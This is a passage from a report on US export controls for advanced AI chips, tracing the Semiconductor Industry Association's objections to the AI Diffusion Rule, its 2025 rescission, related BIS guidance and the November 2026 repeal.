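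SIA attributed this to the foundry due diligence rule, which presumed that logic chips made with 16/14-nanometre or more advanced technology were meant for AI data centres. The presumption applied even before the chips were cut from the wafer, so wafers for quite different products could count against a cap. SIA warned that countries with large packaging industries would exceed their caps simply because so many wafers passed through them.

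An exception in the AI Diffusion Rule answers most of this objection. Private companies outside Tier 3 could receive chips for development, production or storage without a licence if their parent companies and final customers were also outside Tier 3. BIS said that these shipments "do not count toward country caps". SIA described the exception on the next page of its comments but did not apply it to its example. The total of 2.7 million had no legal effect, because BIS set caps by country and did not set a worldwide cap. Taiwan and South Korea, which have the largest advanced chip factories outside the United States, were in Tier 1 and had no cap.

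Double counting could still have happened where the exception did not apply. The exception excluded companies under government control. SIA pointed out that it also left out repair and refurbishment, which US export regulations class as "use" rather than production.

SIA also worried that one-for-one replacements of failed chips would count against the caps, and it was right to ask for clarity. BIS said in the rule's preamble that lost, failed or relocated chips would no longer count, but it included that promise in the regulations only for national operators. For the country caps, the regulations provided only for adding up the chips BIS had licensed since the start of 2025.

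Another gap between the two rules affected factories that needed a licence. Under the foundry due diligence rule, a factory could not rely on specifications from a chip designer that BIS had not approved. SIA said that without those specifications, the factory could not calculate the TPP that BIS required on a licence application. The manufacturing exception would have spared many other factories this problem.

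SIA also repeated the December letter's doubt about BIS's resources. BIS expected about 800 additional submissions, a modest number for worldwide licensing. Some supporters of the rule had similar concerns. CNAS (2025), a national-security think tank in Washington, endorsed the rule's main aims but urged officials to match any revision to their capacity to enforce it. Anthropic asked for more funding for BIS.

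### Whether customers would turn to China

In its broadest claim, SIA extended its "design out" argument to the caps, arguing that they would push foreign customers towards other suppliers. Its comments named competitors that Neuffer had not, citing press reports that Alibaba Cloud was expanding its AI services overseas and that Huawei had unveiled a data centre in Egypt. The Huawei report dated from May 2024, eight months before the rule, so it cannot show the rule's effect. The reports show that Chinese companies wanted foreign customers, but not that they could supply enough chips. SIA gave no estimate of lost sales.

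China's chip supply was the main weakness in SIA's argument. Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered half as much computing power per watt as Nvidia's GB200, according to Anthropic, and only about 20% of the earlier 910B chips were free of defects when manufactured. CSIS judged that Huawei was one or two generations behind in both performance and manufacturing capacity and could not replace Nvidia in the short term. American AI chips were scarce too, so a buyer in Texas would probably have taken a chip that BIS kept out of Malaysia. While the shortage lasted, the caps would mostly have moved sales from one country to another. Anthropic had its own interest in the caps, because it competes with foreign buyers for computing power.

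The rule also gave Tier 2 companies a reason to stay with American suppliers. To become authorised operators, they had to show that they no longer depended on advanced AI chips or networking equipment from China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* argued that this encouraged companies to leave China's AI ecosystem for the American one. CSIS pointed out that many countries had installed Chinese networking equipment because it was cheap, and that replacing it would be difficult and expensive.

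Over a longer period SIA's prediction is more plausible, though the customers might not choose Chinese chips. CSIS thought that a group of Tier 2 countries might build their own AI systems, less advanced than American ones but good enough to make them less dependent on Washington. They might also rely more on openly published AI models, many of them Chinese. CSIS accepted that the United States might find this acceptable if it expected artificial general intelligence within two or three years. But it warned that the rule might prove "too heavy-handed and self-defeating" if Washington wanted lasting control of the world's AI infrastructure.

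## The May 2025 rescission and what followed

In the second week of April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule and propose an alternative before companies had to start complying on 15 May. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), called it a "rushed midnight rule". Their arguments resembled those of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). The senators predicted that buyers in Tier 2 countries would turn to cheap Chinese substitutes or build AI systems beyond the reach of US export controls. They also complained that Biden's officials had "inexplicably" left Israel out of the top tier.

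SIA used the same word about NATO allies in its own comments, filed on 15 April, after the senators had written. There it asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to "rethink" a "flawed" rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

The decision was widely known by early May. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. BIS formally announced the rescission on 13 May, after what Szkutak (2025), in *Trump administration officially rescinds Biden's AI diffusion rules*, described as a week or so of rumours. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce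 the rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date for either.

BIS published two versions of the announcement. In a PDF dated 12 May, it wrote that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated 13 May, that the department had "announced" one. "Initiated" was more accurate, because a press release cannot remove a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations, and the rule stayed there for another 18 months.

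### The government's reasons and SIA's

BIS and SIA agreed on two points. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. SIA had similarly argued that such complicated controls would make US firms less competitive. BIS also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", which resembles SIA's complaint about Poland and Czechia. But BIS did not mention how Biden's officials had made the rule, which had been Neuffer's first objection in January, and it did not predict that customers would switch to Chinese chips.

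The overlap does not show that SIA brought about the decision, since Nvidia, the senators and several foreign governments had also objected. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) noted that press reports had predicted the rescission would coincide with President Trump's trip to the Middle East that week, during which American companies were seeking AI deals. BIS also announced its decision two days before the comment period closed.

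### The guidance on Huawei, diversion and model training

BIS issued three guidance documents on the same day. None was a regulation, but WilmerHale explained that they could still create licence requirements. Some export rules apply only when a company has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, and a company that has been warned in writing will find it hard to claim it didn't know.

In one document, BIS applied General Prohibition 10 to Huawei's Ascend AI chips. This rule bars companies from dealing in goods when they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS reasoned that Ascend chips are powerful enough to need a licence and are covered by the foreign direct product rule, so Huawei's suppliers had probably broken US law in making them. Anyone who knowingly bought, used, financed or serviced such a chip could face fines, prison or the loss of export privileges. BIS made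 an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* described the guidance as treating the use of Ascend chips anywhere in the world as a violation. BIS's web page now refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) recorded an updated press release on 16 May.

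This guidance was relevant to SIA's fear of losing customers to Chinese suppliers because it made the main Chinese alternative legally risky for foreign buyers. It also showed those buyers again how far Washington claims jurisdiction, which SIA regards as a reason for companies to avoid American parts.

The diversion guidance listed warning signs that a buyer may be passing chips on. They included a customer that bought no such chips before 2022, a large order to a home address, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its customers are based outside China. BIS also advised sellers to check whether a data centre has the infrastructure to run servers drawing more than 10 megawatts.

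The third document dealt with Chinese companies that use American chips abroad to train AI models. A seller may need a licence if it knows that the model will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applies when the chips go to a foreign cloud company that trains the model for a Chinese customer. Americans who support such work can also be liable.

### SIA's reaction

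Neither Neuffer nor SIA appears to have published a statement on the rescission. Nvidia welcomed it, and Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, told a Senate committee that her company was "happy". Su chaired SIA's board in 2026, but in May 2025 she was speaking for AMD.

The day after the announcement, David Isaacs, SIA's vice president of government affairs, testified to the Senate Finance Committee on supply chains and spent much of his time on tariffs. In *Testimony of David Isaacs* (2025), he praised the Trump administration's approach to "smart regulation" and asked for a chip trade agreement with allies that would include aligned export controls. He did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule. The hearing's focus on trade may explain the omission, though SIA also had reason to wait for the replacement before celebrating.

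SIA made its first substantial comments in June, when Aaron Woolf, its director of global policy for economic security, complained to a BIS advisory committee that the lack of a formal repeal was causing "a fair amount of regulatory uncertainty". Officials had told some companies that they could still use the licence exceptions created by the rule, even though BIS planned to rescind it. Some members did not know whether the chip controls of October 2022 and 2023 still applied. The Export Compliance Daily headline *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is 'Incredibly Unclear,' Industry Officials Say* came from Woolf's account of what members were telling SIA.

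Woolf also objected to the new guidance. BIS had warned companies against taking any action "with respect to" the suspect Chinese chips, and members could not tell what that phrase covered. A company selling uncontrolled goods often cannot know whether its customer's equipment contains an Ascend chip. He said SIA had asked BIS to publish answers to common questions. Earlier in the meeting, a BIS official had said some were coming.

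His request for consultation repeated earlier ones. SIA still wanted the advisory subcommittee on export policy revived, and Woolf urged BIS to involve industry early enough to get new controls "right the first time". But he credited Trump's officials with "openness" and said BIS had briefed SIA when asked.

Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told the committee she would advise clients to comply with the rules as published, because a notice on a website might not protect them if BIS later changed its position.

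### Eighteen months without a repeal

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later showed that Laird's caution had a legal basis. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses, which can vote to overturn it.

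Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), decided on 12 May, GAO accepted that the planned rescission was not yet a final act. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone, and should have gone to Congress. It added that the rule remained legally in effect. The Trump administration had thus suspended the rule in practice with less formal procedure than the Biden administration had used to make it, which included publishing a regulation and inviting comments. SIA's members gained from the shortcut but also faced the confusion that Woolf described.

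BIS had tried to complete the rescission earlier. On 26 February 2026 it sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and put a more streamlined framework in its place.

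In May 2026 BIS answered part of the question Woolf had raised eleven months earlier by reminding exporters that the older regulations still applied, including licence requirements for sales to companies headquartered in China (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update*, 2026).

### The formal repeal in November 2026

BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) gives the repeal's Federal Register citation. The repeal ended the worldwide licensing system, with its tiers and country caps. It also ended the control on AI model weights, the numerical parameters a model learns in training.

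BIS kept two parts of the old framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is the licence exception for companies that make chips, which addressed much of SIA's complaint about counting wafers several times. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

The new rule restored the licence requirements that applied to China and other countries of concern before January 2025, and added Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with BIS citing the risk of diversion. Johnson (2026) also reported the five-country requirement in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

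SIA had objected to broad tiers that caught close allies. The list of five countries is much narrower and comes with a stated reason, and Poland and Luxembourg no longer face a cap. But the list includes Singapore, which SIA had wanted BIS to treat as low-risk, and Malaysia, which CSIS had expected the old rule to hit hardest. The exemption for American companies also gives the large US cloud firms an advantage over local rivals, as SIA had warned when it predicted a "global oligopoly".

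The rule's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies, or others from arms-embargoed countries, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS counts data centres that share work as a single system as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between linked buildings. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

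The new rule gives SIA at least as much to complain about on procedure as the old one did. BIS again issued an interim final rule, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Biden's officials had given companies 120 days before most requirements applied, whereas most of the new rule took effect on publication, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. Morrison Foerster judged that the industry had expected some of the changes but not others. In its announcement, BIS (2026) mentioned no consultation with industry. It said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual because BIS normally writes export controls.

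### Whether the objections changed under Trump

SIA's best-documented response to one of the Trump administration's own controls concerns the affiliates rule of September 2025. With this rule, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by those companies. SIA estimated that this restricted thousands more firms, and possibly tens of thousands.

SIA's *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025), filed on 29 October, repeat all three of its complaints about the Biden rules. SIA objected to the United States acting without allies and predicted that "foreign competitors will readily supply products without export licenses". It warned that customers would "design out" American goods, asked for at least 60 more days to comply, and called for "meaningful engagement" with companies while officials are still making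 policy. It also quoted a passage from its own comments on a Biden-era proposal.

The argument about lost markets is stronger against the affiliates rule than it was against the AI Diffusion Rule, because the affiliates rule mostly affects ordinary products that many foreign firms also make, whereas few companies could match Nvidia's AI chips in early 2025. SIA still gave no figure for lost sales, but it said its members had licence applications worth billions of dollars waiting at BIS.

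SIA took a friendlier tone. It thanked the administration for its policy of cutting compliance costs, but argued that the affiliates rule would hinder Trump's own plan to spread American AI technology abroad. BIS suspended the rule less than two months after issuing it, but Miller & Chevalier attributed the suspension to trade talks with China, not to industry's objections.

SIA also supported the administration when its policy favoured exports. Speaking for the association, Isaacs welcomed the American AI Exports Program, which promotes sales of American AI technology abroad.

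On 5 September 2025, Neuffer (2025) wrote to congressional leaders of both parties with "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority in purchasing advanced AI chips. On 2 March 2026, he opposed the Chip Security Act, which aimed to make exported chips easier to track. Both bills would have put new conditions on foreign sales, so his opposition fits SIA's usual position. But neither was a Trump administration rule, so his opposition does not show whether he would have criticized one as sharply as he had criticized Biden's.

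Neuffer had left the job before the November 2026 rule could test that. SIA announced in January 2026 that he would retire (Circuits Assembly, *John Neuffer to Retire as SIA President and CEO*, 2026). Michael Robbins, previously head of a trade group for drones and robotics, was due to take over on 1 October, according to I-Connect007. Robbins issued SIA's 16 November statement on the new rule, which Targeted News Service carried.
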